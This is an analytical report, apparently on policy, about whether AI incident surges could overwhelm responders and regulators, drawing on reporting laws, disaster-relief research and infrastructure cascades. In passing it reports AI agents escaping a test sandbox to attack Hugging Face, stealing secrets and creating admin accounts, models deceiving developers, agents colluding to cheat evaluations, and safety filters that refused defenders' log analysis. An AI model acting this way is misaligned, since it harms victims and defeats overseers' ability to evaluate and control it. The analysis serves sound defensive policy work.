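New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's SB 53. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). As Sidhu and colleagues note, New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so developers will often have to report the same event to both states.

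A short reporting deadline helps officials notice a surge early, but it takes engineers away from the response when they are busiest. Suppose a faulty update causes 30 reportable incidents, the developer discovers them all on one day, and each full report takes 20 staff hours, for a total of 600 hours. If staff work eight hours a day, seven people could finish the reports in 15 days (about 11 working days), but meeting a 72-hour deadline would take 25 people.

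The first reports can be brief, though. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Developers can amend it later. If a first notice takes an hour, two people could write all 30 within 72 hours. A quick notice followed by a fuller account is probably the best arrangement for a surge, provided officials don't answer each notice with a long list of questions.

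SB 53 sets no such deadline for the state. It requires that Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers, but only that it "may review" reports from the public. An overloaded office could therefore stop reading the public's reports without breaking the law, although users and bystanders notice many incidents that developers miss. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes how to triage incident information as one of the design choices California still has to make.

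States that receive the same reports also waste effort if each has to assess them from scratch. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. One state could then assess a report and share its assessment with the others. More importantly, an official in New York could see that California had received a similar report the day before, which could help reveal a common cause.

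Outsiders can't easily do this matching, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. The exemption is reasonable, since a report might describe an unrepaired security flaw. California does publish summaries, but they are annual, anonymous and aggregated. If a surge began in February, researchers might have to wait until the following January to see it in the official figures, unless someone in government told them sooner.

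### Harm that stays below the threshold

SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage applies to each incident separately, and so does New York's. Suppose 30 unrelated AI failures each destroy $40 million of property and injure nobody. Together they cause $1.2 billion of damage, but none comes close to the threshold alone.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also fell below California's threshold, in this case because it injured nobody. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer can count without any injury, but not if the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Snow told legislators that what his office knew about such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from voluntary disclosures. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points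 out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can therefore say how often companies have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

Lowering the threshold would bring in more of these cases but also more reports to read. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The extra reading might be manageable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 319 incidents on X in their busiest month. If each produced a report that took four hours to assess, eight full-time officials could keep up. Investigating them all would take hundreds of people, so a lower threshold would be practical only if officials were willing to close most reports after one reading.

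An easier option is to have developers report totals. Large developers already have to send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They could add a count of the incidents that fell below the threshold and the estimated damage. Officials wouldn't learn much about any one incident, but they would at least see the combined damage from, say, 30 failures of $40 million each.

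### Whether busy leaders miss serious events

The effect of attention on government decisions is hard to measure because the most serious events usually get the most attention. If a flood gets both news coverage and government aid, its severity may explain both. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, got around this by looking at what else was in the news at the time.

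Researchers studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US government sent relief to about one in five, and the main American evening news programmes covered about one in ten. For each disaster, the researchers checked whether the Olympic Games took place in the days that followed and measured "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave its top three stories, averaged over the next 40 days. The more of a half-hour programme those stories fill, the less time is left for a foreign disaster. The Olympics don't affect how severe a disaster is, so if victims get less help during the Games, it can't be because they need less.

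A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to be in the news. It was also 6 points less likely to receive relief, a fall of nearly a third, since only about 20% of disasters received any. An extra 2.4 minutes of news on the top three stories reduced a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 points and its chance of relief by 3. Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a blog post about the study, reports its estimate that a disaster at the busiest times for news needed six times as many casualties as one at the quietest times to have the same chance of relief.

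The effect was probably concentrated in borderline cases, because officials would have helped after an enormous earthquake and ignored a small landslide regardless of news coverage. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, though with a standard error of around 25 points. Averaged over all disasters, the effect of coverage was probably no more than 16 points.

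One objection is that big events might distract officials directly rather than through the news. The results held up when the researchers excluded the most political Olympics, and in a separate test that excluded the third of each year with the highest news pressure. The distinction hardly matters for AI incidents, because either way the victims of a borderline incident are less likely to get help when officials are busy with something else.

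Later research is consistent with this, though it tests different questions. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) found that Israeli attacks on Palestinians were more likely on days before predictable events that dominated American news, which suggests that governments consider when people are paying attention. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that coverage abroad rose after disasters and depended strongly on the number of deaths, but that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got far more of it than floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. An AI system that suddenly shuts down a port would similarly get more coverage than one that wrongly refuses benefits to thousands of people over a year.

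The comparison with disaster relief has a serious limit. For most of that period, an American ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000, so attention alone was often enough to get some relief. Restricting an AI company also requires attention, but it takes far more than that, including evidence, lawyers and sometimes a new law.

In research on how governments set their agendas, the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner found that most US federal programmes' budgets barely change from one year to the next, while a few change enormously. Moderate changes are rarer than they would be if officials adjusted steadily to new information. Jones and Baumgartner argue that this happens because agencies can work on many routine matters at once, but top leaders can consider only a few. A problem that needs more than a leader's signature may therefore grow for years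 with little response and then suddenly get a very large one.

### What governments did after July

The response to the Hugging Face attack shows how long it takes governments to gain the authority to act on an incident that already has their attention. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
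| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | none unless it becomes law |
| 10 August | California legislators question OpenAI, Anthropic and Cal OES | none directly |
| mid-September | California's governor orders agencies to develop safety plans | depends on the rules that follow |
| 29 September | AI companies sign an accord with the White House | voluntary commitments |
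| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | depends on the court |
| 17 November | New York's attorney general announces an AI unit | enforcement of a law that takes effect in January |

The fastest response used a bill that had already been drafted. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Its sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, then cited the attack as an example of why the law was needed. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it.

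The bill would fill a gap in authority, but it would leave every decision to the secretary, who is very busy. If officials requested 12 shutdowns in a week and the secretary needed half a working day to consider each, the decisions would take six working days even if the secretary did nothing else. Deputies could decide the smaller cases under written criteria, leaving the secretary only those that would affect many customers.

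The bill's reporting rules would also leave out many incidents. Developers would have to report events such as 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a structured test, so a company could argue that the exclusion covered it. Each of the 30 failures, at $40 million, would still fall below the damage threshold.

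California could have had more authority by then. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a kill switch and annual outside audits. Eight members of Congress had written to him calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the July attack. Newsom's order of September 2026 revived parts of it, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

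The federal government chose an agreement instead, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An accord is much quicker to adopt than a law, and the auditors could add some investigative capacity. But the accord doesn't give any official the power to overrule a company that refuses to stop a model.

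California sued OpenAI nearly four months after the company's disclosure. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), reported the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can make OpenAI and its competitors more careful, and it can force a company to hand over records. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail", according to Mission Local. But a court is unlikely to decide such a case in time to help contain an incident.

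Governments can act much faster when they already have the authority, or think they do, as with the 90-minute order to Anthropic in June. The difference between 90 minutes and several months depends mostly on whether officials had to obtain authority first, and very little on how serious the events were.

### Whether attention wears out or builds up

Many incidents could tire politicians and voters until they ignore new ones. The incidents could also build pressure until governments act, in which case a period of saturation might partly correct itself.

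The events of 2026 look more like pressure building up. After the July attack, the public learned of more cases in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acted without permission. LAist described Newsom's order as a response to alarm over rogue AI incidents in general, not just the July attack. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they called for a stronger SB 53. By late October, California legislators wanted a "comprehensive" set of rules (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). However, the July attack alone might have led to these responses.

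There is also some statistical evidence against media fatigue. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was around 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the same programmes had covered a disaster of the same type, on a different continent, within the previous three days. Editors may have seen the second event as part of a story they were already telling.

Both pieces of evidence come from conditions very different from those in this threat. The 2026 reaction followed a handful of prominent incidents rather than hundreds, and three days is too short to show whether people get bored over a year. The disasters also had to be of the same type. A hospital's scheduling assistant and a bank's trading agent might fail in the same week without anyone connecting the two, so independent failures may build less pressure than a series of similar ones.

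Over months, a series of incidents probably makes new laws, budgets and offices more likely, but within a busy week, the biggest incident probably still draws attention away from borderline ones. In May 1999, the networks covered a school shooting near Atlanta instead of a storm in India that reportedly killed 278 people. The storm's victims got no US relief, while victims of a similar storm a year earlier had received both coverage and relief. If AI incidents overwhelm responders in March, a good law that Congress passes in November may help with the next surge, but it will come too late for people whose cases went unanswered in March.

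### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the US announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could matter a great deal if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, because Chinese officials might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack.

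There seem to be no published rules on how many cases the channel can handle at once, or which come first. Before telling Beijing that an intrusion was an accident, American officials would need to find out whose agents were responsible and be fairly sure that nobody had ordered it. The first step alone took OpenAI and Hugging Face nine days in July. If a single team handled the checks and needed two days for each case, the last of five simultaneous cases would wait eight days before anyone started on it.

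Repeated accidents would also make each explanation harder to believe. One message saying that a company's agents got out of control is plausible, but after five in a month, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that some of the intrusions were espionage. American officials might suspect the same after similar messages from Beijing. The two governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on a standard first notice, saying only that an incident has happened, which systems it affects and that an investigation has begun. They could also reserve part of the channel for incidents involving weapons or power grids, so that a series of minor cases couldn't block messages about them.

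Most other countries are less prepared to exchange such notices. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. If an incident began in a country without such arrangements, officials in Washington or Beijing might first learn of it from the news and have no counterpart there who could tell them what had happened.

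## How unresolved incidents cause further ones

An AI incident that is still waiting for an investigator or a government's decision may cause other incidents. In the earlier examples, a backlog clears once new incidents arrive more slowly than responders can resolve them. It might never clear if the unresolved incidents keep causing enough new ones. Nobody has documented such a spiral among AI incidents, but engineers have studied similar ones closely in power grids and cloud computing.

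### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the outage to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working shortly after 14:14. It had stalled on a single alarm, and new data piled up until they overflowed the available memory. When its server failed, the stalled software moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The operators didn't know that the alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was fine.

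Four major power lines then failed within about an hour.

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its emergency limit | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | contact with a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | contact with a tree |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% | contact with a tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star | over 120% | overload |

The first three lines failed while operating within their limits because FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath them grow too tall. Each time a line failed, its power shifted to the remaining lines. This overloaded smaller lines, 16 of which eventually failed. The Sammis–Star line failed because the earlier failures had pushed it past its limit, not because of trees.

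A neighbouring power company phoned FirstEnergy's operators at 14:32 about a line that had briefly switched off, but they had no alarm for it and didn't follow it up. A nuclear plant operator rang three times to report voltage problems. FirstEnergy's operators kept separate handwritten logs and rarely told one another about such calls, so none of them clearly recognised a possible emergency until about 15:45.

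After Sammis–Star failed, the blackout spread across the northeast in about seven minutes and shut down more than 500 generating units. The task force concluded that nobody can stop such a cascade once it starts. Before the cascade started, FirstEnergy could have prevented it by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of the demand that eventually lost power. It had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators didn't try to do it by hand. They may not have understood the danger until it was too late to prevent the cascade.

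The cascade ended without anyone stopping it. The disturbance weakened with distance, stronger networks to the south and west absorbed it, and the northeast became disconnected from the rest of the eastern grid.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A major outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in October 2025 continued for nearly 12 hours after engineers had repaired the original fault. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a timing error at 11:48 pm on 19 October deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Engineers found the problem within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

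By then there was a second problem, in the service that rents out virtual machines. Its management software has to check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and it can't start new virtual machines on a server without one. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours. When the database came back, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish. The software then queued new attempts, leading to what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

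As an invented example, suppose the software can renew 100 leases a minute, and any attempt that takes more than five minutes fails. If it works on 1,000 leases at once, each takes ten minutes, so every attempt fails and has to start again. If it works on no more than 400 at once, each batch takes at most four minutes, and it renews all 1,000 in ten minutes. Investigators could have the same problem if they opened too many AI cases at once and the logs expired before they had finished any of them.

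AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. The software had renewed all the leases by 5:28.

But the delay had created a backlog in another system, which connects new virtual machines to the network. Automatic health checks tested some machines before their connections were ready and wrongly treated working equipment as faulty. The results kept changing, which overloaded the checking system, and the automation then took working equipment out of service. Engineers had to switch off this automatic response at 9:36 am. The outage ended at 2:20 pm.

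### Chains of incidents

A branching process is a simple model of how incidents lead to others. Each incident causes r further incidents on average, each of those causes r more, and so on. One initial incident therefore leads to an average total, including itself, of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the total is twice the initial number of incidents. If r is 0.9, it is ten times as large.

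If r is 1 or more, the average total has no limit. A chain that starts with a single incident may still die out by chance. When r is 1.5 and the number of follow-up incidents has a Poisson distribution, about 42% of chains die out. But if 20 incidents each start a chain, the probability that all 20 die out is about one in 40 million. In practice, growth would stop at some point, because no vulnerable systems would be left or somebody would shut the model down.

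Follow-up incidents can overload responders long before r reaches 1. If new incidents keep arriving from outside, the chains also multiply the weekly number of incidents by 1 / (1 − r). The table shows the effect on the 20 teams in the earlier examples, who can finish 20 incidents a week.

| r | Total from 20 initial incidents | Outside incidents a week that would fully occupy the teams |
|---|---|---|
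| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 2 |

At 18 incidents a week, the teams use 90% of their capacity if no incident causes another. If one in ten does, they have no spare capacity.

### When overload outlasts its cause

The branching model keeps r constant, but r could easily rise when responders fall behind. In that case a temporary surge might cause a permanent overload.

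Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) contrasts it with ordinary overload, in which a system slowed by a shock, such as a burst of requests, recovers when the shock ends. In a metastable failure, the system stays slow. The term comes from Bronson and colleagues' *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), which describes failures that engineers had seen over years of running large systems. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues then found such failures in public incident reports from many organisations (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*).

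The Amazon outage fits the definition. The missing addresses triggered the overload, but repeated attempts to renew leases kept it going after the addresses were restored. Retrying is normally sensible, and it became harmful only because so many attempts were failing at once.

In a blog post about the paper by Bronson and colleagues, Brooker (2021) objects that such problems were already well known in health care, control systems and operations research. If he is right, they aren't limited to computers, which makes it more plausible that they could affect people responding to AI incidents.

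Suppose 12 incidents a week arrive from outside, and the 20 teams can still finish 20 a week. An incident that a team takes promptly causes 0.1 further incidents on average, but one that waits more than a week causes 0.5.

| Situation | r | Incidents a week, including follow-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams take incidents promptly | 0.1 | 13.3 | teams keep up |
| Every incident waits more than a week | 0.5 | 24 | backlog grows by 4 a week |
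| Every incident waits, but someone stops each agent on the first day | 0.3 | 17.1 | backlog shrinks by about 3 a week |

These teams could cope indefinitely if they never fell behind, but a backlog of more than about 20 incidents would keep growing even after the surge that caused it was over. If a surge left ten incidents waiting, a new one would wait only about half a week, and the teams would soon catch up. If it left 40 waiting, as the four-week surge did in the earlier example, new incidents would wait two weeks and cause enough follow-ups to keep the backlog growing.

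Once past that point, a return to the old level of 12 outside arrivals a week would not be enough for the teams to recover. Arrivals would have to fall below ten. The last row shows that the teams could also recover by stopping agents before anyone has time to investigate them. AWS's engineers did something similar when they limited incoming work, and FirstEnergy's operators could have done so by cutting off some customers. However, AWS could empty its queues because the software could try again later, whereas responders who emptied theirs would abandon people who still needed help.

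In this example delay causes new incidents, while in the earlier one about forgotten details it made each incident take longer. A real team could face both. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations to predict when a computer service is vulnerable to such a failure. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI incident response, and it would be difficult without measurements of how r changes with delay.

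### What could connect AI incidents

Delay could let harm spread. An agent that nobody has stopped may steal more passwords, or other agents may act on false information that it has published. The attack on Hugging Face is some direct evidence that an unresolved AI incident can lead to another, since OpenAI's staff missed several warning signs before it. But OpenAI has said that its staff didn't understand the signs, not that they were too busy, so the case is no evidence that overload caused the delay.

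Failures can also remove the tools that responders need, as has happened repeatedly in infrastructure. FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms just before they needed them. During the first three hours of the Amazon outage, customers couldn't open support cases, and AWS's engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could make further progress. An outage at Microsoft in November 2026 disrupted Teams, which many companies would use to coordinate a response, as well as Defender, a security product, and Intune, which manages employees' devices. People responding to AI failures would likewise lose a tool they needed if a model they relied on failed.

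Exhausted staff might leave, which would increase the load on those who remain. This is the closest human equivalent of the power lines in Ohio. If 18 incidents arrive each week and two of the 20 teams resign, the other 18 have no spare capacity, and more of them may resign. But this is mostly conjecture without resignation figures from October 2026.

Even if nobody leaves, overload may make each response worse. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) argue that overload lengthens the time government security teams take to detect and respond to attacks. They cite a 2025 survey in which 66% of security operations teams could not keep up with their alerts. They also describe a broader loop. If nobody is clearly responsible for an AI incident, the right response may never start, slow recovery hinders monitoring, and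 the resulting legal problems take up time that managers could have spent on reform. The survey is evidence of overload, but the loop is a theory based on earlier literature, and they say it still needs testing through interviews and case studies.

### Rushed repairs and the outages of November 2026

Responders may also cause new incidents by rushing repairs to old ones. A series of American outages in November 2026 offers some evidence of this, though less than much of the commentary suggested.

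In one week, people had trouble with email, banking and flights. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency. The FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Officials said there was no sign that the outages were connected.

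Engineers traced almost all of the US outages to routine maintenance or software bugs, according to eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026). Experts blamed old, complicated systems and the rush to protect them from new threats created by AI. Senator Mark Warner said AI tools were finding weaknesses so quickly that organisations felt pressure to fix them immediately, "often all at once". Steven Jackson, an information scientist at Cornell University, said systems that constantly run at full capacity are harder to upgrade in an orderly way.

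The NSA outage is the clearest example of a repair that caused a new problem. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems at the NSA had failed to come back up after staff installed security fixes in response to October's PHP alert. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, since staff often install security fixes during such maintenance. If Clayton was right, a security flaw disrupted a classified network even though no attacker had used it there.

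Microsoft's outage also began with a repair, but there is no evidence that anyone had rushed it. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that the defect lay dormant for months before it disabled more than 80% of the affected gateway servers. According to Microsoft's post-incident report (2026), three ordinary conditions together triggered the defect on 12 November: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Even without the extra traffic, the 14% cut in capacity meant that each remaining server had to carry about 16% more. When servers stopped responding, the service automatically moved their traffic to others, as power had moved between lines in Ohio. Microsoft said that AI agents were not the cause.

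The link to AI is even weaker for the other outages. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and the aviation agency blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) quotes Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, who considers such cascading failures a decades-old problem unrelated to AI-written code.

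It isn't clear that outages had become more common. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But it counted three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. A few unrelated failures can fall in the same week by chance, and people probably report more problems when outages are in the news.

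Security fixes can also put people who haven't installed them at risk. According to a Google report cited by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, attackers use AI to study fixes, identify the flaws they repair and exploit those flaws. A company too busy to install a fix may therefore be in more danger after the fix is released than before.

Nobody has measured how often responders to AI incidents introduce new faults. METR came close to providing an example when it put a service with a bug back online after a security warning. Retraining a model in a hurry could remove one kind of misbehaviour and introduce another. Routine updates can also go wrong, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Investigators would therefore need to compare hurried and unhurried repairs to learn how much haste matters.

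### Why AI failures may spread less than blackouts

When a power line fails, its electricity moves to other lines at once, but no such link connects a bank's trading agent in Frankfurt to a hospital's scheduling assistant in Leeds. If independent AI failures affect one another only by competing for responders, r should be close to zero while responders have time to spare and rise only after a backlog forms, perhaps not by much.

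A chain that depends on human delay would also develop more slowly than the 2003 cascade, which spread in minutes. An incident waiting for an investigator might take days or weeks to cause another, which would give providers time to pause the models they host.

Some AI systems are connected more directly, though. Thapa and colleagues warn that failures could spread between parts of critical infrastructure through shared models, data and automated decisions. They imagine an AI assistant that recommends an unsafe action to a grid operator because an attacker has tampered with one of its sources. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts the recommendation. Other tools then reuse the false information, which strains neighbouring systems and delays containment. This hypothetical case starts with an attack, but a misbehaving agent could also put false information into shared records. The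 failures that followed would not be independent, and r could be much higher than for the bank and the hospital.

Responders could estimate r with fairly little effort by recording whether an earlier incident caused each new one. In the branching model, when r is below 1, the share of incidents caused by earlier ones equals r. For example, if r is 0.5, 20 initial incidents lead to 40 in total, half of them caused by earlier incidents. If earlier incidents caused five in every 100, r would be about 0.05.

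The estimate would be too low if investigators missed connections between incidents, and too high if they concluded that one incident had caused another when both had the same cause. A single average could also understate the danger during a backlog, because r might be 0.02 in quiet months and 0.5 when incidents pile up. Responders would need to calculate r separately for incidents that waited and incidents that didn't, and allow for the possibility that the ones they left waiting were less serious from the start.

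## Whether response capacity can grow fast enough

Responders would be much harder to overwhelm if their numbers could grow as fast as the incidents, and AI may make that possible. Human experts can't be trained quickly, but a company that runs a million agents can also start thousands of AI investigators within minutes. These investigators become more capable as the agents do. If this works, it removes one of the main assumptions behind the threat, which is that the supply of skilled work can't grow while the incidents are happening.

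If the number of staff stayed fixed, AI would have to take over the response work quickly, because the human work per incident would have to fall as incidents rose. If incidents grow by 50% a year, as in the AI Incident Database, human work per incident must fall by a third each year, which seems achievable. If they grow 4.9-fold in five months, as in the count of posts on X, it must fall by about 80% in that time, and people could do only a small part of each case.

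### What AI can already do

Hugging Face relied heavily on AI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes language models that sort the company's security data every day. The company discovered the break-in by connecting several signals from these models. AI agents then read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, built a timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, though no human team did the same job for comparison.

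OpenAI used AI to search millions of its models' past runs for similar misbehaviour, according to its technical report. People could not have read that many runs.

AI can also repair software. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for fully automated systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. This is better evidence than a company's account of its own work, because the organisers knew where the flaws were. But repairs only protect people once those who run the software install them.

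### What still needs people

AI can sort alerts, read logs and draft repairs with little help, but somebody has to act on the results. SANS, an American organisation that trains security staff, says that Hugging Face's systems raised alerts during the attack, which fell on a weekend, but rated them too low in severity, and nobody on call got a message. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day.

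OpenAI also had a delay on Sunday 19 July. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud system and created an administrator account. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that time passed before anyone started investigating and how much the investigation took. AI could have shortened the investigation, but a person still had to decide to stop the test. OpenAI is now specifying who may make such decisions, including who may approve restarting a system.

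Some steps need people, however skilled the AI, because they require permission, legal authority or physical access. An AI investigator can't read another company's records without permission, and only an official with legal authority can order a provider to withdraw a model. Someone also has to visit computers that won't start.

These steps limit the whole response. Suppose the 20 teams in the earlier examples investigate 20 incidents a week, and one manager with authority to stop customers' systems can consider 25. AI then makes investigation ten times as fast, but two people have to check its findings, which takes two hours per incident.

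| Step | Incidents a week before AI | Incidents a week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the cause | 20 | 200 |
| Check the AI's findings | not needed | 40 |
| Authorise containment | 25 | 25 |
| Whole response | 20 | 25 |

A tenfold improvement in investigation raises total capacity by only a quarter, to 25. Former investigators could help with the checking, but the total would stay at 25 because that is the most the manager can handle. A second manager with the same authority would raise it to 40, and more checkers could then raise it to 50. So once AI is doing the investigations, the easiest way to add capacity may be to let more people make decisions, or to write rules that let staff stop an agent without asking for approval.

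AI could make some of those decisions itself, much as a circuit breaker trips automatically. But customers might not accept that for a hospital system, where a mistaken shutdown could injure someone.

### When AI responders refuse

The July attack also showed that safeguards can stop AI from helping the victim. Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading models through their makers' paid services. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's account doesn't name the blocked models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

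Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies connected their cases. The refusals hampered the responders, but probably not for long, since the log analysis still took only hours. Hugging Face hasn't said how much time it lost. The switch also meant that it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

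Few victims could switch so easily. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it had suitable hardware and people who knew how to use it. SANS warns that arranging a replacement can take weeks, and advises small teams to rent computing power instead of buying it and to approve the arrangement in advance. SANS sells courses in these skills, so it has an interest in recommending preparation, but a team can check the advice with little effort by giving its usual model an old attack log and seeing whether it refuses.

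Providers can give known defenders fuller access while keeping the safeguards for other users. Removing them for everyone would also help attackers, and Hugging Face says it isn't asking for that. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such an access programme, but only after the attack. During a surge, defenders could face delays in getting approved. If 300 organisations applied in one week and a provider could vet ten each working day, the last would wait six weeks. Hospitals, power companies and response firms would do better to apply before a surge.

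### When AI responders are wrong

An AI investigator may also share weaknesses with the system it investigates, as when METR's AI reader adopted the attacking agents' point of view. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes a statement from the METR inquiry that its AI helpers had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". Using a model from another developer should help somewhat, though models from different companies also make similar mistakes.

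A backup model could also have hidden faults. SANS recommends testing for them before relying on the model, and says Hugging Face had not yet tested its own backup model this way.

If AI investigated 200 incidents a week and people spent two hours checking each, the checking would occupy ten full-time staff. Checking a random tenth would need only one person, but if 5% of the AI's conclusions were wrong, that person would see about one of the week's ten errors. Random checks are a good way to estimate the AI's error rate, but they leave most individual mistakes uncorrected. Staff could therefore check every case where a mistake could do serious harm and only a sample of the others.

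AI agents can leave unusually confusing evidence. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a review of the Hugging Face attack, explains on SANS that the agents had scattered test code that looked just like software for hiding an intruder. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell which code was dangerous. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists such rebuilding among the measures that worked, along with replacing credentials in bulk and using AI to reconstruct the timeline.

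### Four disasters and one workforce

People will therefore remain part of the response, and an organisation that runs short of them can try to borrow some. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) works on this principle, with a national workforce that it sends wherever a disaster strikes in the United States. According to Federal Times' *How FEMA’s tough 2017 lessons are informing disaster response*, the agency aimed to have enough staff for two disasters at once. In 2017 it had four close together: hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, and then wildfires in California.

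The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020) that FEMA had 11,656 staff ready for disaster work at the end of September 2017, 29% below its long-term target of 16,305. Most of these staff were already committed when Hurricane Maria struck, and 18 of FEMA's 23 groups of specialists had no more than a quarter of their staff available.

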